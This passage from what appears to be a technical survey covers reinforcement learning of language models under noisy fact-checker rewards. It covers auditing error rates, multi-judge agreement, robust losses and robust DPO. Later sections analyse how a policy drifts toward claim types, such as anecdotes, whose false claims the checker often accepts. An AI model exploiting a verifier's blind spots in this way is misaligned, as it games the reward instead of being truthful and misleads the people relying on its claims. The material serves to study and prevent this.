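So ρ0 = 70/250 = 0.28 and ρ1 = 120/750 = 0.16. The tool accepts more than a quarter of false claims, but its precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, is still 90% because three quarters of the policy's claims are true.

The 200 labels give an estimate of ρ1 that is accurate to within about 0.03 with 95% confidence, but the estimate of ρ0 is accurate only to within 0.12. Most of the uncertainty about ρ0 comes from having found just ten false claims among the accepted ones, so checking more accepted claims would be the best use of further labels. Another 200 would narrow the margin for ρ0 to about 0.08.

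For planning an audit, the number of cases needed to estimate a rate ρ to within ±d with 95% confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² · ρ(1 − ρ) / d²

Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.10 with a margin of 0.03 requires 384 false claims. If a quarter of the policy's claims are false, an auditor must label about 1,540 random claims to find that many. If only 5% are false, the auditor must label about 7,680, so the audit needs more labels as the policy makes fewer false claims. Estimating the rate separately for ten types of claim would require 3,840 false claims, or about 15,400 labels if a quarter of the claims in each type are false.

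These figures assume that the tool's errors on different claims are independent. They often aren't, for instance when several claims depend on the same missing page. If m claims have errors with an average correlation c, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)·c)

independent ones. At the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker, eight responses to one question are worth 1.7. An auditor should therefore take one claim from each of many prompts, not many claims from a few.

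The claims should also come from the policy itself. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their reward models' error rates on labelled calibration sets. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers used for at least one of the models were made by corrupting correct ones. A checker may catch such errors more easily than the plausible ones a language model makes. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, with uncertainty intervals, at the start and end of training, since the rates can drift as the policy changes.

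The people who audit the tool also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong, as are 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Factual claims are often harder to judge than mathematical steps or programs.

Small labelling errors can greatly distort the estimate of ρ0. Suppose the auditors in the example mislabel 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, independently of the tool. They would report 14% of the accepted claims as false instead of 10%, because most accepted claims are true, so more true claims would be mislabelled as false than the reverse. The estimate of ρ0 would rise from 0.28 to 0.36, and that of ρ1 only from 0.16 to 0.17.

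Auditors who make the same mistakes as the tool, for instance because they read only the pages it retrieved, can make both estimated error rates too low. They need to be free to consult other sources, and they should not see the tool's verdict first. They also need a way to mark claims as unclear. A developer can then calculate the rates twice, counting the unclear claims once as true and once as false. If the two results differ a lot, more auditing won't help until somebody decides what reward an unclear claim should get.

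### Running the tool several times

Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix without labels. Their algorithm records every reward the agent receives for each action in each state and treats the most frequent value as the true one. It then fills in the matrix by counting how often the recorded rewards differ from that value, and updates it as more observations arrive. The equivalent for a fact-checking tool is to run it repeatedly on the same claim.

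Using the majority verdict to estimate the error rates works well when the tool's errors are independent across runs. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the majority of nine runs would be wrong for about 2% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones, so the estimated rates would be close to the real ones.

The method requires the true reward to be fixed for each state and action. Otherwise, as Wang and colleagues point out, a noisy observation of a fixed reward can look like a clean observation of a random one. For example, an action that earns a reward 80% of the time produces the same record as one that always earns a reward but whose reward goes unrecorded 20% of the time. The truth of a dated, specific claim is fixed, so fact-checking meets this condition better than many other tasks.

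A bigger practical problem is that a policy seldom writes the same response twice. In Atari games, where exact states also rarely recur, the team treated adjacent frames as one state. Grouping similar claims would be risky, because "born in 1867" and "born in 1868" are nearly identical but at most one is true.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) describes the **distributional reward critic**, which also uses similarity but learns it from the data. This neural network predicts how the observed rewards are distributed for a given state, action and next state. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and learns to predict which interval the observed reward will fall into, with a loss that penalizes distant misses more. The algorithm then moves each observed reward to the most likely interval and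 trains the policy on the result. A more general version also infers the number of intervals by training several critics and looking for the point where finer divisions stop increasing the loss.

In tests with rewards corrupted by a confusion matrix, the critics got the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best older method. The corruption depended only on the true reward, as the theory assumes.

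Both methods fail when a tool repeats its mistakes. If a checker uses stored web pages and no random sampling, it will give the same verdict all nine times it checks a claim. The majority verdict then always matches the individual verdicts, so both estimated error rates are zero, whatever the real ones are.

If the tool repeats some errors every time it checks the same claim, majority voting measures only the rate of its other errors. Suppose a tool always rejects 30% of true claims because no page supports them, and rejects the rest by chance 3% of the time. Its real ρ1 is about 0.32, but majority voting would count the first group as false claims correctly rejected and estimate ρ1 at about 0.03. The critic might correct an isolated mistake by comparing the claim with similar ones, but if the tool usually rejects true claims about little-known people, the critic will learn to predict rejection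 as the clean reward for those claims.

Even if the errors are random, the most common verdict must be the right one for both true and false claims, so ρ0 and ρ1 must both be below one half. This is stricter than requiring a positive J. If ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.6, then J = 0.3 and a policy can still learn from the raw verdicts. But the tool rejects most true claims as well as most false ones, so the critic would give both a reward of 0, and the policy could not learn to tell them apart.

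### Appeals to a second model

A second checker can catch mistakes that the first one repeats. In the appeals procedure of Cai and colleagues, the small reviewing model, TinyV, sees a random share q of the rule-based checker's rejections. If A is the number of answers that the first checker accepted and F the number of rejections that the second model overturned, the estimate is

ρ̂1 = (F/q) / (F/q + A)

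Dividing F by q scales the sample up to all the rejections, a standard step in survey statistics called the Horvitz–Thompson correction. The numerator estimates how many correct answers the first checker rejected, and the denominator estimates the total number of correct answers. One text version of the paper has only F in the denominator, apart from tiny constants. That would give about 1/q, or 10 when q = 0.1, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The formula here follows the paper's description in words, which counts the accepted answers as true positives.

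In the audit example, with q = 0.1, the second model would review 30 of the 300 rejections. If it judged them all correctly, it would overturn about 12, which scales up to 120 across all 300. The estimate would be 120/(120 + 700) = 0.146, slightly below the true 0.16, because the 700 acceptances include 70 false claims. With so few appeals per batch, the estimate is also noisy, so the team smooths it with a moving average over recent batches.

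The method assumes that false acceptances are rare compared with true ones, which is reasonable for the rule-based checker but less so for a fact-checker, particularly one that accepts whatever it cannot contradict. Even with fixed error rates, the bias depends on how truthful the policy is. The table shows the average estimate for a tool with ρ0 = 0.28 and ρ1 = 0.16, using two versions of the second model that both accept every true claim they review.

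| True claims in the policy's output | Second model accepts no false claims | Second model accepts 15% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.23 |

For the weaker policy, the estimate is either half the true value or almost 50% above it. Most of the accepted claims and most of the rejected claims are false, so small weaknesses in either checker matter more. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported, so it isn't clear which column is closer to practice. Forward correction tolerates a poor estimate of ρ1, so the error does less damage there.

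Cai and colleagues acknowledge that appeals against rejections also provide no calibrated estimate of ρ0. Backward correction needs that rate too, so in a further experiment they had a larger model, CompassVerifier-3B, review samples of both rejections and acceptances. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.0% with appeals alone, 34.5% with backward correction and 34.9% with forward correction. These downstream results do not show how accurate the estimated rates were, because the reference verdicts also came from a model.

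Whether to review a fact-checker's rejections or its acceptances first depends on its design. VeriScore seems to make most of its errors by rejecting claims, so having a second model recheck its rejections would suit it. A tool that looks only for contradictions needs its acceptances reviewed first. In both cases, the second model must be able to find what the first one missed. If it reads the same retrieved pages, it will often confirm a rejection that was due to missing evidence.

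### Several checkers at once

Appeals treat the second model as the authority, but a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 needs no authority and estimates every checker's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. It can start with a majority vote on each claim. It uses these provisional labels to estimate ρ0 and ρ1 for each checker. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to the better checkers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

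The method can succeed without labels because it assumes that, once the truth of a claim is given, the checkers' errors are independent. Any tendency to agree must then come from the truth itself. If a share p of the claims is true, the covariance between the verdicts of checkers 1 and 2 is

c₁₂ = p(1 − p) · J₁ · J₂

With three checkers there are three such equations, and combining them isolates one checker's signal factor:

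J₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / (c₂₃ · p(1 − p))

Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns, which are p and two error rates for each of the three checkers. The developer must also assume that the checkers are better than chance, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout would fit the verdicts equally well. Two checkers are not enough, because they give only three numbers for five unknowns.

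Shared errors can make this calculation favor the checkers that share them. Suppose half the claims are true and three checkers each have error rates of 0.2. Checkers 1 and 2 always give the same verdict, while checker 3 errs independently. The method would estimate error rates of zero for checkers 1 and 2 because they always agree. It would attribute every disagreement to checker 3 and estimate its error rates at 0.32, making the only independent checker look the least accurate.

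Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is much like a fact-checker's decision about a claim and a passage. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority answer was treated as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used above for audits, the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

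All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these shared errors may be fair disagreements with the human majority, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided people. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

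Dawid and Skene's method did not recover the accuracy lost to the correlation. Its inferred labels were correct for 70.7% of the pairs, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It beat the vote on one of three other datasets, by 0.8 points. Kohli evaluates only the inferred labels, not the estimated error rates, but the method calculates the rates from those labels.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different model families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where newer models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

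Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The average correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open model's errors was only 0.07. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised that to 3.8. A weaker checker could therefore be more useful for estimating error rates than another strong one. Adding one may not improve the verdicts, though, since the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

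These experiments gave all the judges the same text and involved no web search. Fact-checking tools that search the same web also share sources, which probably makes their errors more correlated. If the top results repeat a myth, every tool that reads them may accept it, however different the underlying models are. Giving each tool its own sources would reduce this overlap, but the tools would then sometimes disagree only because their sources cover different things.

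Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. Finding shared errors does not require perfect labels. Randomly flipping up to 10% of them changed the estimated correlation for a panel of ten judges only from 0.21 to 0.23.

### What verdicts alone cannot show

For a single tool and one type of claim, the verdicts reveal only the acceptance rate, ρ0 + J·p. This is one number that depends on three unknowns: p, ρ0 and ρ1. Suppose a tool accepts 70% of a policy's anecdotes about historical figures. All of these situations would produce that rate:

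| Share of anecdotes that are true | ρ0 | ρ1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.50 |

In the first row the tool is perfect, and in the last it is more likely to approve false claims than true ones. More verdicts would make the estimate of the 70% more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. Statisticians call quantities that the data can't determine *unidentifiable*. Wang and colleagues' remark about fixed and random rewards describes the same problem, in which two different explanations predict exactly the same data.

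Work on label noise commonly assumes that some examples, called *anchor points*, have a known true label. The tool's acceptance rate is 1 − ρ1 on claims that are certainly true and ρ0 on claims that are certainly false. If the error rates are constant across claim types, a developer could measure ρ0 and ρ1 on simple geography claims and apply them to anecdotes.

When the tool's error rates depend on the type of claim, estimates from one type may not apply to another. A tool that rarely errs about capital cities may accept most invented anecdotes, and the developer couldn't detect this from its verdicts on capitals. Dawid and Skene's method could be applied to the anecdotes separately, but only with at least three checkers whose errors on anecdotes are independent. Otherwise the developer needs anchor points among the anecdotes, which requires checking anecdotes by hand.

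## Robust losses

Some training methods avoid estimating the tool's error rates by using a *robust loss*, whose minimizer stays the same, or nearly the same, when a specified kind of noise corrupts the labels. The theory comes from classification. In reinforcement learning, the plain policy gradient already has much of this robustness, so a special loss matters more when a developer uses the verdicts differently, such as to choose which answers a model should imitate.

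### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss *symmetric* if its values for all the possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the classifier predicts. For a classifier f that sorts claims into true and false, the condition is

L(f, true) + L(f, false) = C

Let R be the average loss with correct labels, and suppose each label is wrong with probability η. On a wrong label the loss is C minus the loss on the correct one, so

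average noisy loss = (1 − η)·R + η·(C − R)
= η·C + (1 − 2η)·R

The term η·C is the same for every classifier. When η is below one half, 1 − 2η (which is J for symmetric noise) is positive, so the classifier with the lowest R also has the lowest noisy loss. With k labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, this holds for any η below (k − 1)/k.

Mean absolute error meets the condition. If the classifier gives the label a probability u, this loss is 2 − 2u. The two labels have probabilities u and 1 − u, so their losses always add up to 2. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log u. Its values for the two labels add up to 1.39 when u is 0.5 and to 4.62 when u is 0.99, so a wrong label gives a confident classifier a large loss.

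Ghosh and colleagues compared the two losses on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With 30% of the training labels flipped, test accuracy fell from 88% to 65% with cross-entropy and from 88% to 74% with mean absolute error. On handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, accuracy fell from 99% to 59% with cross-entropy, but only from 99% to 98% with mean absolute error. The theorem concerns the minimizer with unlimited data, so it does not rule out a drop in accuracy like the one mean absolute error showed on film reviews.

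With mean absolute error, the average loss is linear in the predicted probability u, so the minimizer assigns probability 1 to the more likely label. A claim with a 55% chance of being true therefore gets the same output as one that is certainly true, and the output can't be used as a measure of confidence.

### Faster training with generalized cross-entropy

Mean absolute error also trains slowly. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, tested it with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has images in 100 classes. Mean absolute error reached a best test accuracy of 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes. Cross-entropy weights each example's gradient by 1/u, which concentrates training on examples the classifier gets wrong, whereas mean absolute error gives every example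 the same weight.

Their generalized cross-entropy lies between the two:

(1 − u^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. Its gradient weight is u^(q−1), where u is the probability the classifier gives to the label. When u is 0.01, the weight is 100 with cross-entropy, about 4 with q = 0.7, and 1 with q = 1. With q = 0.7, hard examples therefore still get more weight than easy ones, but a wrong label has much less influence than it would with cross-entropy.

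The drawback is that the minimizer moves a little. For two labels, 10% symmetric noise and q = 0.7, Zhang and Sabuncu's bound puts the clean loss within 0.041 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.43. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric and applies it to generalized cross-entropy.

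### Peer loss

Symmetric losses are designed for equal error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* proposes a loss for unequal ones. For each example, the method draws two others, A and B, at random and computes

L(own prediction, own label) − L(prediction for A, label of B)

If the error rates are constant, noise multiplies the average of the ordinary loss by J and adds

ρ1·L(f, false) + ρ0·L(f, true)

This addition depends on the predictions but not on the labels, so the mismatched pair contains it too, and subtracting removes it. The result is J times the peer loss with correct labels. The developer only has to know that J is positive.

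However, minimizing the peer loss minimizes the sum of the classifier's own false-positive and false-negative rates, which gives the most accurate classifier only if half the examples are true. Otherwise the guarantee allows an excess error of up to |2p − 1|, where p is the share of true examples, or 50 percentage points if 75% are true. Weighting the subtracted term corrects this, but the right weight depends on the difference between ρ0 and ρ1. The paper tunes the weight on held-out noisy data.

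In the paper's tests, peer loss often beat the correction by Natarajan and colleagues, even though the correction used the true error rates. On the Splice dataset, with two balanced classes and error rates of 0.2 and 0.4, peer loss reached 90% accuracy, the correction 83% and cross-entropy 71%. But on another dataset with the same error rates and unbalanced classes, peer loss reached 67% and the correction 76%.

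### Unequal and varying error rates

For two labels, the main guarantees are:

| Noise in the labels | Loss | Conditions for keeping the same minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Any symmetric loss | Error rate below one half |
| Asymmetric | Mean absolute error | Both rates below one half, and some classifier has zero loss on clean data |
| Asymmetric | Peer loss, applied to the count of mistakes | J above zero, and half the examples true |
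| Rate varies between examples | Any symmetric loss | Rate below one half on every example, and some classifier has zero loss on clean data |

Zero loss means that some classifier is right and certain about every example. Without this condition, unequal noise rates can change which label the loss favours. In the earlier example of a claim that has a 55% chance of being true but usually gets the label "false", mean absolute error favours "false", as cross-entropy does. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive, but symmetric losses did well in experiments where it may not have held. With randomly chosen unequal rates on the film reviews, mean absolute error reached 84% and cross-entropy 79%.

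Ghosh and colleagues prove a weaker result for cases where the error rate varies between examples and zero loss is out of reach. It assumes that the noise is equally likely to flip either label of a given example. If the best clean loss is R_min and the highest error rate on any example is η_max, training on noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most R_min / (1 − 2η_max). For example, if R_min is 0.05 and η_max is 0.4, the bound is 0.25, five times R_min.

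Other work also has to restrict the noise. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) adds a term to cross-entropy that encourages confident predictions, and proves that the modified loss is robust if the true classes are well separated and every kind of example has enough correct labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that when noise depends on both the example and its label, even the best method has a worst-case error at least proportional to the noise level.

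Errors in real labels often depend on the example, though most theory of robust losses assumes they don't. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a statistical test that found this dependence in Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset.

### Expected reward as a robust loss

A short derivation, rather than a published theorem, links mean absolute error to reinforcement learning. Suppose a classifier samples its answer from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is u, the probability it gives to the label. Mean absolute error is 2 − 2u, so maximizing the expected reward is the same as minimizing mean absolute error.

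A language model's expected reward for a prompt is also linear in the probabilities it assigns to responses. If the tool's error rates are constant, an expected true reward of p becomes ρ0 + J·p, so the best policy is the same as with a perfect tool when J is positive.

This result is stronger than the one for mean absolute error in classification, because it allows unequal noise rates even if no policy is perfect. Noise adds ρ0 whatever the policy does, whereas in classification unequal rates add a term that changes with the predictions, which is why peer loss has to subtract it.

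Training with the policy gradient is also slow, as it is with mean absolute error. The gradient of π is π · ∇ log π, so a true answer with a probability of one in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight it would have if the model were trained to imitate it. This is one reason for the slow progress that Rad and colleagues predict when a policy is nearly always wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the updates larger on prompts the policy nearly always gets wrong, but it also makes the objective non-linear. The constant-noise argument then guarantees only that true answers still get a higher average advantage than false ones.

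### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

A simpler way to use a fact-checker is to sample answers, keep those the tool accepts, and train the model to imitate them. The training loss for each accepted answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it, so the loss is no longer linear in that probability.

Suppose 60% of the sampled answers are true, ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1. Out of every 100 answers, the tool accepts 54 true ones and 8 false ones, so about 13% of the training set is false. A model that fits this set perfectly will give false answers about 13% of the time. That is much lower than the original 40%, but more training on the same set will not reduce it further. A policy gradient with the same tool can in principle bring the share of false answers close to zero, since the tool's J is 0.7.

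The difference arises because imitation training keeps its sample fixed. Its first step on the model's own accepted answers points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step, but policy-gradient training then draws new answers, while imitation training keeps fitting the old ones. A developer can narrow the gap by sampling and filtering again. Each round multiplies the ratio of false to true answers by ρ0/(1 − ρ1), which is 0.22 here. If the model fits each set perfectly and the error rates stay constant, the false share falls from 40% to 13%, then 3%, then 0.7%.

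A robust loss could also help within one round, but it can reinforce false answers. Suppose the accepted answers to a question are 87% "Warsaw" and 13% "Paris". Cross-entropy teaches the model to reproduce that mixture, while mean absolute error teaches it to answer "Warsaw" every time. But if the original model answers a question correctly only 10% of the time and otherwise always gives the same false answer, the same tool would accept two false answers for every true one. Mean absolute error would then teach the model to give the false answer every time. Policy-gradient training would still favour the true answer, which earns an average reward of 0.9, against 0.2 for the false one.

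Generalized cross-entropy reduces this effect but still gives less weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. Some of these are false acceptances, but others are correct facts about obscure people, which the developer most wants the model to learn.

### Preference pairs and robust DPO

Developers can also use the tool to rank answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs automatically, either by checking claims with a retrieval system or by using a method that needs no retrieval. They trained Llama-2 on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. On topics held out from training, a larger share of the model's claims was correct than with ordinary training on human feedback or with decoding methods designed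 for factuality.

The DPO loss for a pair is

ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the KL weight β times how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the tool ranks a pair wrongly, minimizing the loss raises the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each pair is in the wrong order with the same probability ε, below one half. Their loss is

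[ (1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the confusion-matrix correction with both error rates equal to ε, so the method needs an error rate despite its name. The theory assumes ε is known, but in practice the team tunes it by cross-validation. They prove that, for a simplified class of policies and data that cover the possible answers well, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean data.

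The formula simplifies to

ℓ(z) − z·ε / (1 − 2ε)

The added term is linear in z, so its values at z and −z sum to zero, which makes it a symmetric loss. Robust DPO therefore amounts to ordinary DPO plus a symmetric loss whose weight grows with ε. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds a term of the opposite sign, +ε·z, which lowers the model's confidence in every ranking.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews, using preference pairs of which 40% were ranked in the wrong order. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on clean pairs also reached 0.99. On dialogue, with ε set to 0.1, Llama-2-7b's win rate improved over the starting model's by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with conservative DPO.

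**Why a fact-checker's flip rate is not constant.** Suppose every answer has ten claims and the tool misjudges each claim with probability 0.1, independently. The tool ranks two answers by the number of claims it accepts. How often it gets the order wrong depends on how far apart the answers are:

| True claims in the two answers | Wrong order | Tie | Flip rate, ties broken at random | Flip rate, ties dropped |
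|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 15.5% | 24.4% | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| 8 and 6 | 5.8% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| 8 and 4 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

So even the simplest noise in the claims produces a flip rate that varies between pairs. Suppose a developer breaks ties at random and sets ε to 0.13 for all of them. For a pair whose real flip rate is εᵢ, the average loss is then

ℓ(z) + z·(εᵢ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

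For answers with 8 and 7 true claims, the correction is too weak, and the loss is lowest when the model prefers the better answer with a probability of about 80%. Without any correction, that probability would be 72%. For answers with 8 and 4 true claims, the correction is too strong, and the loss keeps pushing the model towards the better answer, however strongly the model already prefers it. Neither error reverses the preference, since both flip rates are below one half. Dropping ties and pairs with similar scores would make the flip rates lower and more even, but would leave less data.

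A bounded symmetric loss avoids both the choice of ε and the endless push. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, such as the sigmoid loss σ(−z). It proves that reward models trained with these losses still rank answers in the right order under constant noise, even if the flip rate depends on which of the two answers is better. If flip rates vary between pairs, the calculation by Ghosh and colleagues applies to each pair separately, and the pair's loss is multiplied by 1 − 2εᵢ. With ties broken at random, the pairs in the table would get weights of 0.45, 0.75 and 0.97. Close pairs would count for less, which seems reasonable when the tool can barely distinguish the two answers.

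This works because the errors in the example don't depend on what the claims are about. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based reinforcement learning in which the noise depended on features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings, this noise greatly reduced the performance of a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

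### Robust objectives for PPO and GRPO

*Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) adapts symmetric cross-entropy, a classification loss, to PPO and to A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm. "Symmetric" here means that cross-entropy is used in both directions, from label to prediction and back, not that the loss meets the condition of Ghosh and colleagues. The reverse part is nevertheless proportional to mean absolute error once a constant replaces the logarithm of zero. The paper tests the loss on control tasks, film-review sentiment and summarization, and finds that PPO benefits more than A2C. It attributes this mainly to PPO's use of slightly outdated samples and to its normalization of advantages, which can turn a positive advantage negative and so affect the policy as a wrong label would.

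There is little evidence on objectives for GRPO that don't require known error rates. *VIMPO* (2026) uses the reward only to train a value estimate, and updates the policy with an advantage computed from the ratio of the model's own probabilities. With 25% of rewards flipped, both VIMPO and GRPO lost accuracy, but VIMPO remained more accurate than GRPO on every mathematics benchmark in the comparison, most clearly on the AIME contests. The paper suggests that separating value training from the policy update makes the update less sensitive to wrong rewards. However, the flips were random, so the result may not extend to a checker that makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

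*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) considers wrong reference answers instead of random flips. It distinguishes wrong answers that the policy can produce from those it cannot, because training can reinforce only the first kind. If the policy never produces the wrong reference answer, the only effect is that correct responses go unrewarded. The paper proposes refining the labels during training rather than changing the loss.

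*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that two popular variants, adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, did no better than basic GRPO on a dataset whose wrong labels the team had checked. Dynamic sampling discards groups where every response has the same reward. Gupta and Joshi add that forward correction failed on these labels even with the true noise rates. The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the policy was already inclined to give those answers. According to the survey, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

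## Which guarantees survive when errors depend on the claim

A fact-checker's error rates usually vary with the subject, the wording and the available evidence, so it can score some kinds of claim too generously and others too harshly. If the rates vary only between prompts, most of the earlier results still hold. They also hold if a developer knows the rates for each kind of claim and uses them to correct the reward. A correction based on one pair of average rates can fail, even if both averages are exact.

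### The gradient with several types of claim

Suppose each claim has a type z, and the tool has its own rates ρ0(z) and ρ1(z) for each type, with signal factor J(z) = 1 − ρ0(z) − ρ1(z). The observed reward for a claim of type z averages ρ0(z) + J(z)·r*. Putting this into the policy gradient gives

E[r · ∇ log π] = E[J(z) · r* · ∇ log π] + E[ρ0(z) · ∇ log π]

The first term is the true-reward gradient with each claim weighted by the J of its type. The second term, which was zero when ρ0 was constant, is now the gradient of the policy's average ρ0, so it pushes the policy towards claim types whose false claims the tool often accepts.

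For example, suppose a prompt asks for one interesting fact about a historical figure, and the policy can answer with a date or an anecdote. The tool and the policy have these rates:

| Type | Share true | ρ0 | ρ1 | J | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 80% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Anecdotes | 50% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.775 |

Replacing a date with an anecdote lowers the true reward by 0.30 on average. In the observed gradient, this replacement changes the first term by 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.80 × 0.8 = −0.465, which favours dates, but changes the second term by 0.60 − 0.05 = +0.55. The total change is +0.085, so training favours anecdotes.

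Cai and colleagues describe the same problem as a covariance. Their corrections assume that, once the truth of a response is given, the verdict is independent of how the policy sampled it. Without that assumption, their calculation has an extra term, the covariance between the verdict and the score function among responses with the same true reward. For claim types, the full gradient becomes

E[r · ∇ log π] = J̄ · ∇E[r*] + P(false) · Cov(ρ0(z), ∇ log π | false) − P(true) · Cov(ρ1(z), ∇ log π | true)

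where J̄ is the signal factor calculated from the pooled rates, meaning the tool's rates over all the policy's false claims and all its true ones. If the policy gives dates and anecdotes equally often, the pooled rates are ρ0 = 0.443 and ρ1 = 0.112, so J̄ is 0.446. For a switch from dates to anecdotes, the three parts are −0.134, +0.157 and +0.062, which again add up to +0.085. Most of the distortion comes from false anecdotes that the tool accepts, and the rest from true dates that it rejects.

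Correcting the reward with pooled rates can rescale the first part but cannot remove the covariances. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking whether superficial features of a response both predict the verdict well and affect how likely the policy is to write it. If they do, the covariance may be large, and Cai and colleagues recommend making the verifier harder to fool or modelling its reliability for each kind of response, in addition to correcting the reward.

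### Rates that depend only on the prompt

If the two error rates are the same for every answer to a prompt, the results for constant rates apply within that prompt. True answers get a higher average reward than false ones as long as the prompt's J is positive.

Only the weights of the prompts change, but this can matter when a policy must trade off accuracy on one prompt against accuracy on another. Suppose half the questions are about famous people, with J = 0.9, and half are about little-known people, with J = 0.3. An update that raises accuracy by 2 percentage points on the first half and lowers it by 4 on the second reduces overall accuracy by 1 point, but raises the average observed reward by (0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 4)/2 = 0.3 points. A policy that can answer every question correctly doesn't face this trade-off, so its best behaviour is the same with any positive weights.

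However, a positive average J is not enough, because J can be negative for a prompt about a popular myth and positive for all the others. Good verdicts on the other prompts then don't stop the policy from learning the myth, unless what it learns from them transfers to that prompt.

A developer can make the tool's error rates more similar across answers by asking narrow questions. All plausible answers to "In which year was Marie Curie born?" are years, which the tool would check against much the same pages. "Tell me about Marie Curie" lets the policy choose between different kinds of claims, such as dates, anecdotes and opinions. Even with the narrow question, the rates won't be exactly equal, because the tool may be more likely to wrongly accept 1868 than 1768.

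### Rates known for each type

If a developer knows the rates for each type, backward correction works as before with the type's own rates:

r̂ = (r − ρ0(z)) / J(z)

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Date | +1.19 | −0.06 |
| Anecdote | +1.14 | −1.71 |

A rejected anecdote gets a large negative value to offset the 60% of false anecdotes that the tool accepts. A false anecdote then averages 0.6 × 1.14 − 0.4 × 1.71 = 0, and a true one averages 1. These averages are the same for dates, so the average gradient is the one a perfect tool would give.

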